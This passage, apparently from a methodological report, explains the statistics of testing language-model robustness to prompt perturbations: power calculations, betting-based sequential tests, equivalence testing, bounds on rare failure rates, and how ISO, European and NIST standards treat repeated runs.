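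The main experiments somewhat favour the Bayesian intervals because the researchers drew the true values from the same distributions that their Bayesian methods used as priors. This almost guarantees that those methods have the right average coverage. But the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal ones when the true values did not match the prior. The Wilson interval, which needs no prior, also performed well, so the case against the normal interval does not depend on accepting Bayesian methods.

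### Pairing by prompt

When a claim covers many prompts, the tester should run both versions of each one and analyse the change per prompt. The number of prompts needed for 80% power is then about

7.85 × [τ² + (v₁ + v₂)/K]/Δ²,

where Δ is the average change to detect, τ² is the variance of the true changes among prompts, v₁ and v₂ are the average run variances of the two versions, and K is the number of runs per version of each prompt.

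Suppose the tester wants to detect an average fall of 5 points, the true changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each run variance averages 0.16.

| Runs per version of each prompt | Prompts needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,037 | 2,074 |
| 5 | 233 | 2,330 |
| 20 | 82 | 3,280 |

Repeated runs can partly compensate for a shortage of prompts, but even with unlimited runs, this test needs 32 prompts because the perturbation affects some prompts more than others.

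*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports the same limit in an experiment on whether language models can improve the software that operates them. Score changes across 27 independent series of revisions had a standard deviation of 11.92 points, so the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 6.4 to 6.7 points. The researchers estimated that unlimited repeats would lower this detectable change to only about 5.9 points if each score had a run-to-run standard deviation of 3.99, but to about 2.1 points if that standard deviation were 8. A tester therefore needs to know how much of the variation comes from run-to-run differences before deciding whether to add more runs.

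*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that pooling repeated runs as if they were separate items, the error Miller warns against, also makes p-values unreliable. Suppose a perturbation turns 4 of 30 answers from right to wrong and 1 from wrong to right. An exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.375. If the tester repeats everything ten times at temperature zero and gets identical outputs, the counts become 40 and 10. The p-value then falls to about 0.00002, although the repeats added no information. Averaging the runs for each item before testing avoids this.

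In published figures, a "run" may also mean much more than a single output. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement, where each run is a complete pass through a benchmark. On a 500-task benchmark, 9 runs would produce 4,500 outputs per agent.

For designs with several wordings or changing conditions, simulation is a safer way to choose the number of runs than a formula. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, objects that classical power formulas wrongly treat repeated queries as independent. This objection is too broad for one fixed prompt on a stable service, where each run is a separate draw from the same output distribution, but it does apply to claims about prompts in general or about a service that changes over time. To simulate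 an experiment, the tester generates artificial data with plausible variation between prompts, wordings and runs, then applies the planned test. Repeating this many times shows how often the test detects the change, which is its power. With 1,000 simulated experiments, a power estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

### Pilot runs

A small pilot can help the tester estimate the variation, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of the effect. Naqvi and colleagues advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Suppose a pilot with 20 runs per version gives 14 and 18 "yes" answers, and the tester concludes that 59 runs per version are enough. If the true rise is from 0.70 to 0.80, the main experiment will have only 24% power. Any significant result will also exaggerate the change, because with 59 runs per version the observed difference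 has to be about 15 points to reach significance.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of variation. If 14 of 20 answers are "yes", the Wilson interval runs from 48% to 85%. Detecting a 10-point rise takes 388 runs per version if the starting probability is 48% and 138 if it is 85%. Without a pilot, a tester can assume the worst case, in which both probabilities are near 50%. Detecting a 10-point change then takes about 393 runs per version, and a 20-point change takes about 99.

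When test items come in groups, earlier results can help predict how much the grouping increases the spread of average scores. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied mathematics problems generated from templates. Average scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. Based on pilot data on 15 other questions, the second design was predicted to have 3.49 times the spread of the first, and the ratio in the held-out data was 3.52. Both ratios are medians over 20 splits of the data, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%.

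The prediction was this accurate only when it allowed for sampling from a limited pool of templates. The textbook formula, which ignores that limit, gave ratios 13–21% too low. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, public results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical spread for other systems to within 3% in most designs, but individual systems varied considerably. Qiu studied average scores, so it is uncertain how well a pilot would predict the spread of changes caused by a perturbation.

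### Stopping when the result looks good

The formulas above assume that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Checking the p-value after each batch and stopping once it falls below 0.05 raises the false-positive rate, because every check is another chance for a false positive. For normally distributed data, five equally spaced checks raise the rate from 5% to about 14%, and 20 checks raise it to about 25%. A tester who keeps adding runs and checking indefinitely will eventually find a "significant" effect of any perturbation, even one that has no effect.

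The Bonferroni correction also works here if the tester plans a fixed number of checks. With five checks, each uses a significance level of 0.01, and detecting a rise from 0.70 to 0.80 takes up to 433 runs per version instead of 291. The experiment may end much earlier if the change is large.

Other tests remain valid however often the tester checks the results. *Testing by betting*, for example, measures evidence as winnings in a game that would be fair if the perturbation had no effect. For a yes-or-no question, the tester runs the original and perturbed prompts in pairs and ignores pairs with matching answers. If the perturbation has no effect, the remaining pairs are equally likely to change from "no" to "yes" or from "yes" to "no". The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half on a rise in "yes" answers and half on a fall. Each change from "no" to "yes" multiplies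 the first half by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, and each change in the other direction does the opposite.

If the perturbation has no effect, the average multiplier is 1, so the expected wealth never grows. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%. The tester can therefore check after every pair and declare a change as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Eleven changes towards "yes" and one towards "no" are enough, since they bring the wealth to about 21.6.

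If the true probabilities are 0.70 and 0.90, the betting test's wealth reaches 20 after about 65 pairs on average. This is close to the 59 runs per version that the fixed-size test needs, but the tester cannot know in advance how long a particular experiment will take. Being free to stop at any time also makes the test less sensitive. On the same 12 changed answers, a fixed-size test would give a p-value of 0.006, while the betting test only just crosses its threshold.

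### An auditing test for behavioural shift

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to check whether a model's behaviour has changed after an update. The test sends each new prompt to the old and new versions of the model and scores both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. If b and b′ are the two scores, the wealth is multiplied by

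[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)]/exp(ε).

Here φ is a small neural network that learns which scores distinguish the two versions. It trains only on earlier results, so each bet is fixed before the next scores arrive. Dividing by exp(ε), where ε is a tolerance, keeps the expected wealth from growing unless the two score distributions differ by more than ε, as measured by a distance based on the same kind of network.

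The researchers fine-tuned three small models to remove their safety training and compared the new versions with the originals. With up to 2,000 prompts per test and a tolerance of zero, the test detected almost 80% of the least changed versions of Llama 3 8B, and larger changes took fewer prompts to detect. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%. They ran this check only 24 times per model, so a single false positive would be about 4%, and the main reason to trust the 5% limit is the mathematical proof.

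Another experiment used a change of prompt to set the tolerance. It measured how far Llama 3's translation scores moved when the prompt included worked examples, then tested whether a different model, Aya-23-8B, differed by more than that. The test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 repetitions after only 100 samples, but the gap was large. Aya's average translation score was 0.297, compared with 0.168 for Llama 3 with the simple prompt and 0.177 with the examples.

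A robustness tester can adapt the method by keeping the model fixed and sending it the original and perturbed versions of each prompt. However, the test compares scores pooled over all prompts, so opposite changes on different prompts can cancel out. Richter and colleagues also warn that it is not designed to find changes that affect very few prompts, such as a hidden trigger. If the wealth never reaches 20, the tester has not shown that the change is smaller than the tolerance.

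## Showing that a change is small enough to ignore

To show that a change is small, the tester has to reject the hypothesis that it is large. An *equivalence test* does this by checking whether the data rule out every change at least as large as the equivalence margin. A test that finds no significant difference between two prompts does not show that the model is robust (see the first section).

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

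With 20 runs of each version, a test at the 0.05 level misses a fall in the pass rate from 0.70 to 0.60 about 90% of the time. If a non-significant result counted as robustness, collecting less data would make a finding of robustness more likely. Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is a common mistake in other fields. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

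Adding a power calculation does not fully solve the problem. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, examined the usual method drug companies used to show that two versions of a drug deliver the same average amount into the blood. They declared the versions equivalent if a test found no significant difference and had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence could reach 6% in a small study and nearly 10% in a larger one, and this maximum approaches 20% as studies grow.

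More precise measurements can also keep the method from showing equivalence. In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. This counts as equivalence if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, because the smaller standard error makes the difference significantly different from zero. A prompt tester who used this method would have the same problem, since enough runs make even a 1-point change significant.

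### Two one-sided tests

The *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST, starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the change is at least as large as the margin m. One test tries to reject a fall of m or more, and the other tries to reject a rise of m or more. If d is the observed change and SE its standard error, the tester declares equivalence at the 0.05 level when

(d + m)/SE > 1.645 and (m − d)/SE > 1.645.

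This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 SE, to lie between −m and m. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test allows a 5% error in one direction. The overall error rate is still at most 5%, since the true change cannot be beyond both margins at once. In Schuirmann's example, TOST gives the more sensible answers, finding no equivalence when the standard error is 6 and equivalence when it is 2.

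Lakens recommends considering the equivalence test alongside the ordinary test for a difference, which gives four possible outcomes. The invented data below illustrate them with an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points.

| Runs per version | Pass rates | 95% interval for the change | 90% interval for the change | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 70%, 67% | −9.4 to 3.4 | −8.4 to 2.4 | Equivalent, no detectable change |
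| 2,000 | 70%, 66% | −6.9 to −1.1 | −6.4 to −1.6 | Equivalent, but detectably changed |
| 400 | 70%, 58% | −18.6 to −5.4 | −17.5 to −6.5 | Changed, equivalence not shown |
| 20 | 70%, 65% | −34 to 24 | −29 to 19 | Undetermined |

In the last row, 20 runs per version could not show equivalence even if both versions had passed exactly 70% of the time, because the 90% interval would still extend 24 points in each direction.

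The normal approximation fails when every run gives the same answer, as it did for the intervals in the previous section. TOST then returns a result of equivalence for any margin, however small. When two versions both pass 20 out of 20 runs, the 90% Bayesian interval of about −10 to 10 points is more realistic.

Shuffling labels does not work for an equivalence test either. It simulates data in which the perturbation has no effect, but the null hypothesis here is a change as large as the margin. For measures without a simple standard error, the tester can use a bootstrap interval if there are enough runs.

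### How many runs equivalence takes

If the true pass rate is p for both versions, the number of runs per version for 80% power is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p)/m².

Lakens gives the same formula in units of standard deviations. The formula uses 1.282 instead of the 0.84 used for detecting a change because this test can fail on either side, so each side gets half of the 20% failure rate.

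A clinic may care only whether a rewording makes a chatbot less accurate. It can then check only that the lower end of the 90% interval is above −m, which medical researchers call a *non-inferiority test*. This test uses 0.84 instead of 1.282, so it takes fewer runs. The table gives the number of runs for both tests at a pass rate of 0.7.

| Margin | Runs per version, change in either direction | Runs per version, deterioration only |
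|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 360 | 260 |
| 5 points | 1,439 | 1,039 |
| 2 points | 8,993 | 6,492 |
| 1 point | 35,969 | 25,967 |

The one-sided test supports a narrower claim, and a tester has to choose it before seeing the results. Suppose the original prompt passes 70% of 500 runs and the perturbed prompt passes 78% of another 500. The 90% interval for the change is a rise of 3.5 to 12.5 points, so the perturbed prompt is clearly not worse. But the two-sided test with a margin of 10 points does not show equivalence, because the interval extends past 10.

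These numbers hold only if the perturbation has no effect at all, which is rarely true of a prompt edit. With a margin of 5 points and 1,439 runs per version, power drops from 80% to about 72% if the true change is a 1-point fall, and to 31% if it is a 3-point fall. Restoring 80% power for a 3-point fall takes about 6,660 runs per version.

Claiming that a model is robust to all 20 perturbations also takes more runs. The tester doesn't need to correct the significance level, because one false success can't support the claim unless the other 19 tests also succeed. But if each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, all 20 succeed only about 1% of the time. For an 80% chance that they all succeed with a margin of 10 points, the tester needs about 736 runs per version, compared with 360 for a single test.

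The table's figures are for independent runs of one prompt. For an average over many prompts, the tester can replace 7.85 with 8.56 in the previous section's formula for paired prompts. In that section's example, with 5 runs of each version, the tester needs 254 prompts to show that the average changes by less than 5 points, compared with 233 to detect a 5-point change.

### Justifying the margin

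Statistics cannot determine which changes are unimportant. Schuirmann says that decision should be made by experts in medicine and drug formulation, "not by the statistician!" *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example of a margin with a basis outside the data. On a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, researchers treat 9 millimetres as the smallest important difference because that is the point at which patients start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal".

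A prompt tester can reason from consequences in a similar way. If a clinic's chatbot sorts 1,000 messages a month, a 5-point fall in accuracy means 50 more wrong decisions a month, and the clinic can judge whether it could tolerate or catch them. For choosing between two models whose scores differ by 4 points, a 5-point margin is too wide, because a change within it could reverse the choice.

When no such basis exists, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably test. With 100 runs per version and a pass rate of 0.7, the margin is about 19 points. Reporting this margin shows how little the experiment can rule out, but few people would call a 19-point fall negligible. Lakens accepts that an effect smaller than such a margin could still matter to other people.

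Margins are often round numbers. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, used a margin of 5 points when they tested whether telling models to reason longer improves their accuracy on puzzles. GPT-4o's accuracy went from 28.3% to 29.1%, averaged over three runs of a large set of puzzles. The published standard deviations imply a 90% interval from −2.2 to 3.8 points, which is within the margin despite the small number of runs. The researchers had expected a gain of more than 10 points under a rival explanation and less than 2 under their own. The interval rules out a gain of more than 10 points but doesn't establish that the gain is less than 2, which would have required a margin of 2.

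However the margin is justified, the tester should fix it before seeing the data. In the first row of the earlier table, the result shows equivalence with a margin of 10 but not 5, and anyone who chose the margin afterwards would be tempted to find reasons for 10. Lakens notes that clinical trials are expected to specify the margin in advance, and recommends that any abstract that claims equivalence also state the margin.

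### When the margin depends on the data

*Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of test to 29 metrics that use a language model to score the quality of scientific peer reviews. It compared scores for 674 human reviews with scores for 4,044 rewrites that kept the content but changed the wording. A metric was "sensitive" if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test found a systematic shift, and "robust" if TOST placed the average shift within the margin. A metric could be both if the shift was detectable but negligible.

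Of the metrics, 23 were only sensitive, 6 were only robust, and none were both. The number of pairs may partly explain why none were both. The published p-values suggest that many of the metrics were tested on about 960 pairs. At that number, with the researchers' correction for 29 tests, a metric could be both only if its average shift was between roughly 0.101 and 0.106 standard deviations. With 4,000 pairs, the range would be about 0.05 to 0.15.

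The margin was 0.2 times the standard deviation of each metric's score changes. This makes metrics with different scales comparable, but it gives erratic metrics wider margins. The metric "Relevance Alignment" failed the robustness test although its average rose by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 5. Its score changes varied so little that its margin was also 0.012. "Total Insights", which counts the insights in a review, passed with an average fall of 0.36 because its margin was 0.92. Randomness in the judge's scoring also widens the margin, because it increases the standard deviation. The researchers acknowledge that their classifications depend on this choice of margin. Lakens advises setting margins in raw units when this kind of dependence is undesirable.

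*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studies what happens when a newer model replaces the one that scores research proposals. For each effect they did not find, Zhang and Yang calculated, from their results alone, the smallest margin at which TOST would have succeeded. They call these margins "exclusion bounds" rather than declarations of equivalence because nobody had decided beforehand that effects of that size were unimportant.

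The distinction matters because every data set passes an equivalence test at some margin. The 20-run experiment in the earlier table passes at a margin of 30 points. An exclusion bound is still valid as an upper limit, since the true effect is no larger than the bound in at least 95% of uses, and readers can compare it with their own margin. Giving the old and new judges the same facts about each proposal changed the gap between their scores by 0.06 standard deviations, with an exclusion bound of 0.143. The bound for another comparison was 0.427, and Zhang and Yang say readers should treat that result as inconclusive.

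Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used the same approach to test whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal computations. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model's report rates an altered run as more likely to be altered than an unaltered one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 50%. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models reached about 50.07%, and the bound on their advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points. Most readers would accept a result with such a tight bound as negligible, even without a margin fixed in advance.

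### Rare failures

A margin in percentage points works poorly when failures are rare. A rise in harmful answers from 0.1% to 1% is within a margin of 1 point, but it is a tenfold increase. The tester should therefore set a limit on the failure rate itself or on the ratio between the two rates.

If a model fails with probability p, it passes n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01 and n = 299, this probability is just under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 299 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 2,995 runs without a failure. In general, if there are no failures in n runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n.

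Each failure raises the number of runs needed to keep the limit at 1%, to 473 for one failure and 628 for two. The tester must choose one of these plans in advance, because restarting the count after each failure until 299 runs pass in a row would eventually clear almost any model.

A model passes reliably only if its true failure rate is well below the limit. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, it gets through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, its failure rate has to be about 0.075%, or 1 in 1,340.

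Comparing two rare rates takes far more runs. If the original and perturbed prompts each pass all 299 runs, each failure rate is probably below 1%, but the perturbed one could still be many times higher. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% power takes about 23,500 runs of each version, by the formula for detecting a change. If both rates are really 0.1%, showing that the rate has not doubled takes about 26,000 runs of each version, by a similar approximation.

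A claim about all the prompts users send also requires enough different prompts, not just enough runs. Suppose a model always fails on 2% of those prompts and never fails on the others. A tester who picks 30 prompts at random and runs each ten times has about a 55% chance of seeing no failures. If the tester instead runs 299 randomly chosen prompts once each, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

### What an average can hide

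Opposite changes on different prompts can cancel out in an equivalence test too. If a perturbation raises the pass rate by 20 points on half the prompts and lowers it by 20 on the other half, a test of the average change will succeed at any margin, given enough prompts.

Zhang and Yang found a milder case when Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3 as the judge. The new judge was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter on average, but it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Similarly, Amirshahi and colleagues' "Total Insights" metric passed its equivalence test, but the changes on individual reviews had a standard deviation of 4.6 insights.

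To prevent this, the tester can apply the margin to the average excess disagreement per prompt. For yes-or-no outcomes, a 5-point margin becomes 0.05², or 0.0025. In the example of 20-point changes, the average excess would be 0.04 and the test would fail. This measure can still miss a problem that affects very few prompts. If the pass rate falls by 50 points on one prompt in 100 and the others do not change, the average excess is exactly 0.0025.

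Testing every prompt separately would find such cases, but it requires many runs. With 100 prompts at a pass rate of 0.7 and a margin of 5 points, an 80% chance of showing equivalence on all of them takes about 3,700 runs of each version of each prompt, or about 740,000 in total. An option that requires fewer runs is to name a few important groups of prompts in advance, such as emergencies in a medical test, and test each group.

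### Where the bound stops applying

An equivalence result covers only the perturbations that the tester tried. Lakens points out that a different manipulation or measure might reveal an effect that the first missed. In Ferrara's data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same yes-or-no answer about whether its computation had been altered, so its answers were no better than guessing. But its stated confidence distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 64.7%. A narrow bound on the change in a model's answers therefore does not limit how much its confidence, tone or length may have changed.

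Results may not carry over to another model version either. When Zhang and Yang reworded the scoring instructions without changing their meaning, the standard deviation of scores across proposals fell only slightly for Mistral-Small 3.1, from 0.94 to 0.87, but rose from 0.31 to 0.53 for version 3.2. A tester who had shown that the rewording was harmless on version 3.1 would have been wrong to assume it was harmless on 3.2.

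Small changes can also add up. If five successive edits to a prompt each lower the pass rate by 4 points, each version is within a 5-point margin of the one before it, but the final version is 20 points worse than the first. Zhang and Yang likewise note that their bounds do not limit how far small effects might accumulate over repeated use. A team that edits a prompt regularly should therefore compare each new version with a fixed original.

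Finally, a faulty experiment can make two conditions look equivalent. If a bug sends the original prompt in both conditions, the outputs will match closely and the test will probably show equivalence. A tester can guard against this by including a perturbation known to change the output and checking that the test detects it. Ferrara did something similar by training one model to report alterations. That model classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered runs correctly, which is good evidence that the method could have detected the same ability in the other models if it were present.

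## What standards ask for and what a robustness claim should state

As of December 2026, official guidance on evaluating language models recommends repeated runs and error bars, but the newest international draft on robustness still defines stability as if a model gave one output per input. Neither explains how to separate a perturbation's effect from sampling randomness, so a robustness claim has to include enough detail for readers to check whether the two were separated.

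### The ISO series on neural networks

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) is a technical report that gives background on existing methods. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) is a standard on formal methods, which aim to prove that a network has a robustness property.

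Such proofs usually treat the network as a fixed function, like the image classifier in the first section. A language model fits this only partly, because the prompt determines the next-token probabilities, apart from rounding, but the text is sampled from them. A formal guarantee for a generator would therefore have to limit how much a perturbation can change those probabilities.

Part 3 covers statistical methods. The draft (ISO, 2025) is dated December 8, 2025, and reached stage 40.60, the close of voting, on April 28, 2026. It was probably still unpublished in December. The draft defines stability as the "ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". In one example, the tester swaps neighbouring characters in a text and checks whether the output changes. The system counts as robust if the percentage of failed test cases is below a threshold.

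Suppose two runs of the same prompt disagree 8% of the time, and a generator fails the robustness test if its outputs with and without typos disagree more than 5% of the time. With enough test cases, the generator will almost always fail, even if the typos have no effect.

The draft also allows a tester to measure the drop in average performance. This suits generators better, because an average is meaningful even when individual outputs are random. But the system passes if the measured drop is below the threshold, and the draft does not require an interval around that measurement. If the true drop is exactly at the threshold, the system passes about half the time, however large the test is. The draft does require testers to set and justify the threshold before the assessment, which is also good practice for an equivalence margin.

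The table restates four of the draft's criteria for a generator.

| Criterion | For one output per input | For a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The output stays the same | The output distribution changes by less than a margin |
| Sensitivity | The output stays within a set neighbourhood, or the model's confidence varies within a limit | The distance between the two output distributions, or the change in an answer's probability, stays within a limit |
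| Failure rate | Few inputs produce a changed output | Average excess disagreement is below a threshold |
| Performance drop | The measured drop is below a threshold | The whole interval for the drop is below the threshold |

Two of the draft's other measures would mislead a prompt tester more seriously. One is entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. The draft treats low entropy as a sign of robustness, but if a perturbation changes a model's answer from always "yes" to always "no", the entropy is zero both before and after. A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time under every wording has high entropy, although rewording has no effect on it.

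The other is Monte Carlo dropout, the only method for which the draft calls for repeated passes over one input. Each pass switches off random parts of the network, and widely varying predictions are treated as instability. The test itself introduces this randomness, unlike the sampling randomness of a text generator, and neither kind shows the effect of a perturbation.

The draft comes closest to addressing rounding in its deployment section, which advises testers to check whether new hardware or software affects robustness, including by reordering arithmetic. It treats this as a one-time change at deployment, but on a shared server, as described earlier, the order of additions can vary from one request to the next.

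### Standards for generative systems and for the AI Act

ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a standard designed for text generators, is at an early stage. ISO lists it as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft. It is part of a series on testing AI and covers assessing the quality of prompt-based text-to-text systems. Its stated scope includes red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), methods for interpreting results, and documentation. The scope does not mention repeated runs, although the methods for interpreting results could cover them.

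The European standard matters more for companies because it supports a law. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) explains that under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems need a conformity assessment to obtain the CE marking. The European Commission has requested standards to support this, including one on robustness. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the standards are meant to give companies a presumption of conformity, so authorities presume that a system following the standards meets the corresponding legal requirements.

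The robustness standard has changed its number. It began as part of prEN 18229-2, a joint draft on accuracy and robustness. Comments on the Serbian version, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), closed on January 6, 2026. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. The German standards body's project list, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, shows accuracy and robustness as separate Parts 4 and 5, both begun on August 4, 2026.

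The entry for Part 5 has neither an abstract nor a draft, so nobody outside the committee can yet tell whether it will require repeated runs. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, still names prEN 18229-2 as the upcoming reference on accuracy and robustness, but a company that looks up that number may find the transparency standard instead.

### Guidance on evaluating language models

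The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has addressed repeated runs more directly. It released AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31 and describes the practices as voluntary. No final version seems to have followed by December. (A newer draft, AI 200-2, concerns how organizations can build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) gives October 6 as its deadline for comments.)

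According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft identifies two sources of variation in scores, the random sampling of outputs and the choice of test items. The draft also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for variation due to prompt format, but it presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may fail the same tasks every time, so developers can try to fix those failures, while the other fails different tasks on each run.

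The researchers ran each task five times in their own study, which is enough to reveal inconsistency across a whole benchmark but not on a single task. A model that passes a task 90% of the time will pass all five runs with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Whether repeated runs are essential depends on the claim. A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 19, 2026), distinguishes two targets, as Miller's formulas do. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the exact questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to the document, the simplest error bar (the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n) is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy, where more trials per item make the estimate more precise.

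One run per question is enough to estimate average accuracy, but not to measure how consistently a model answers each question. NIST gives an example with two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Results varied more from run to run on "Formal Fallacies" and more between questions on "Penguins in a Table". A robustness tester would therefore gain more from repeated runs on "Formal Fallacies".

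NIST obtained these figures from *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together. In tests with 22 language models and three benchmarks, this approach often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did. It relies on more assumptions about the data, some of which testers can check.

The most explicit advice on repeated runs is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The document advises evaluators to run several trials per item, report standard errors or intervals, and use power analysis to choose the number of items. It warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero. It also recommends keeping full logs and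 recording the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates and scoring settings.

This guidance concerns tests of capability and excludes the interpretation of results, so it has no rule for comparing original and perturbed prompts. It does recommend that evaluators who adjust their prompts do so on different items from those used for the final result. The same principle applies to robustness tests, so someone who searches for perturbations that break a model should search on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

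### What a checkable claim must state

The table lists what a robustness claim should include, with an invented example. In the example, a clinic uses a model to sort patients' messages by urgency and wants to know whether typing errors affect its accuracy.

| Item | Invented example | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | Model M, version 2.1, from one host, November 2–4, 2026 | Whether the result applies to the model now in use |
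| Decoding settings | Temperature 1, top-p 1, no tools, limit of 800 tokens | Whether users get the same output distribution |
| Prompts | 200 messages drawn at random from 12,000 in the clinic's records | Which other messages the result covers |
| Perturbation | One swap of two neighbouring letters per message, made by a published script | Whether the edit was harmless, and how to repeat it |
| Runs per version | 10 of each message, 4,000 outputs in all, in random order | Whether the test was large enough and free of timing effects |
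| Baseline | Two runs of an unchanged message get different grades 8% of the time | How much variation exists without the perturbation |
| Statistic | Average change in pass rate per message, graded against a fixed answer key | What kind of change the test could detect |
| Margin | 2 percentage points, fixed beforehand because staff can catch 20 extra errors per 1,000 messages | Whether a change of this size matters to the reader |
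| Interval | 90%, calculated from the 200 changes in pass rate | How large the true change could be |
| Correction for multiple tests | None needed, since the clinic planned and ran one test | Whether this result is the best of many |

The baseline for a claim about a specific factor, such as a patient's gender, should also include harmless rewordings. If the clinic cannot publish the messages because of patient privacy, it can publish how it selected them and a few artificial examples, though readers can then check less.

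### A complete claim

Suppose the original messages pass in 1,824 of 2,000 runs and the perturbed ones in 1,810. The clinic could then report:

> Swapping two neighbouring letters in messages like those in the clinic's records changes the average pass rate of Model M, version 2.1, by less than 2 percentage points under the stated settings. The pass rate was 91.2% without the swap and 90.5% with it (difference −0.7 percentage points, 90% interval −1.9 to +0.5).

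The data support this claim because the whole interval lies between −0.02 and +0.02, as an equivalence test requires. The interval's half-width is 0.012, so the standard error is 0.012/1.645, or about 0.0073. The clinic calculates the standard error from the 200 per-message changes.

Treating all 4,000 outputs as independent would give an interval of −0.022 to +0.008, which extends past the margin. In this case the interval is too wide, because it does not account for the precision gained by comparing both versions of the same message.

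The claim passes only narrowly. If the true change is −0.7 points, a repeat of the experiment would meet the margin about half the time. The data do not support several stronger statements.

- "Typing errors have no effect." The interval includes a fall of 1.9 points, so the test rules out only larger changes.
- "The effect is below 1 point." This would need an interval between −0.01 and +0.01.
- "No message is affected by more than 2 points." If ten messages fell by 30 points, ten rose by 16 and the rest stayed the same, the average change would still be −0.7 points. That pattern is compatible with the published interval.
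- "The model is robust to typing errors." The clinic tested one swap per message, and missing words or several errors at once may have larger effects.
- "The model's answers do not change." The statistic covers only whether an answer passes, so the model's explanations or tone could have changed.
- "Model M is robust." A later version or another temperature could give a different result.

The result would also be weaker if the clinic had tried 20 perturbations and reported only the one with the smallest change. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the interval would widen to about −0.027 to +0.013, and the claim would fail.

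ISO's draft rule for performance drops would not distinguish a strong version of this test from a weak one. If the test used 20 messages instead of 200 and measured the same drop of 0.7 points, the interval would run from about −4.5 to +3.1 points, but the system would still pass with a 2-point threshold.

### Are repeated runs too expensive?

Testing 200 messages in two versions takes 400 outputs with one run per version. Ten runs per version take 4,000 outputs and cost ten times as much. How much this matters depends on the task. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 4,000 answers of 500 tokens each cost $20. If each run is an agent's attempt at a long programming task and costs $5, 4,000 runs cost $20,000.

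The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to balance the number of trials against their budget and to start with a small trial. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. For claims about an average, evaluators can easily calculate how a cheaper design affects precision.

The designs in the table would give an interval about as wide as the published one, assuming that the run variance in the clinic's test averages 0.04 per message and the true changes have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Together, these two values match the published interval.

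| Runs per version | Messages | Total outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,550 | 3,100 |
| 2 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 350 | 3,500 |
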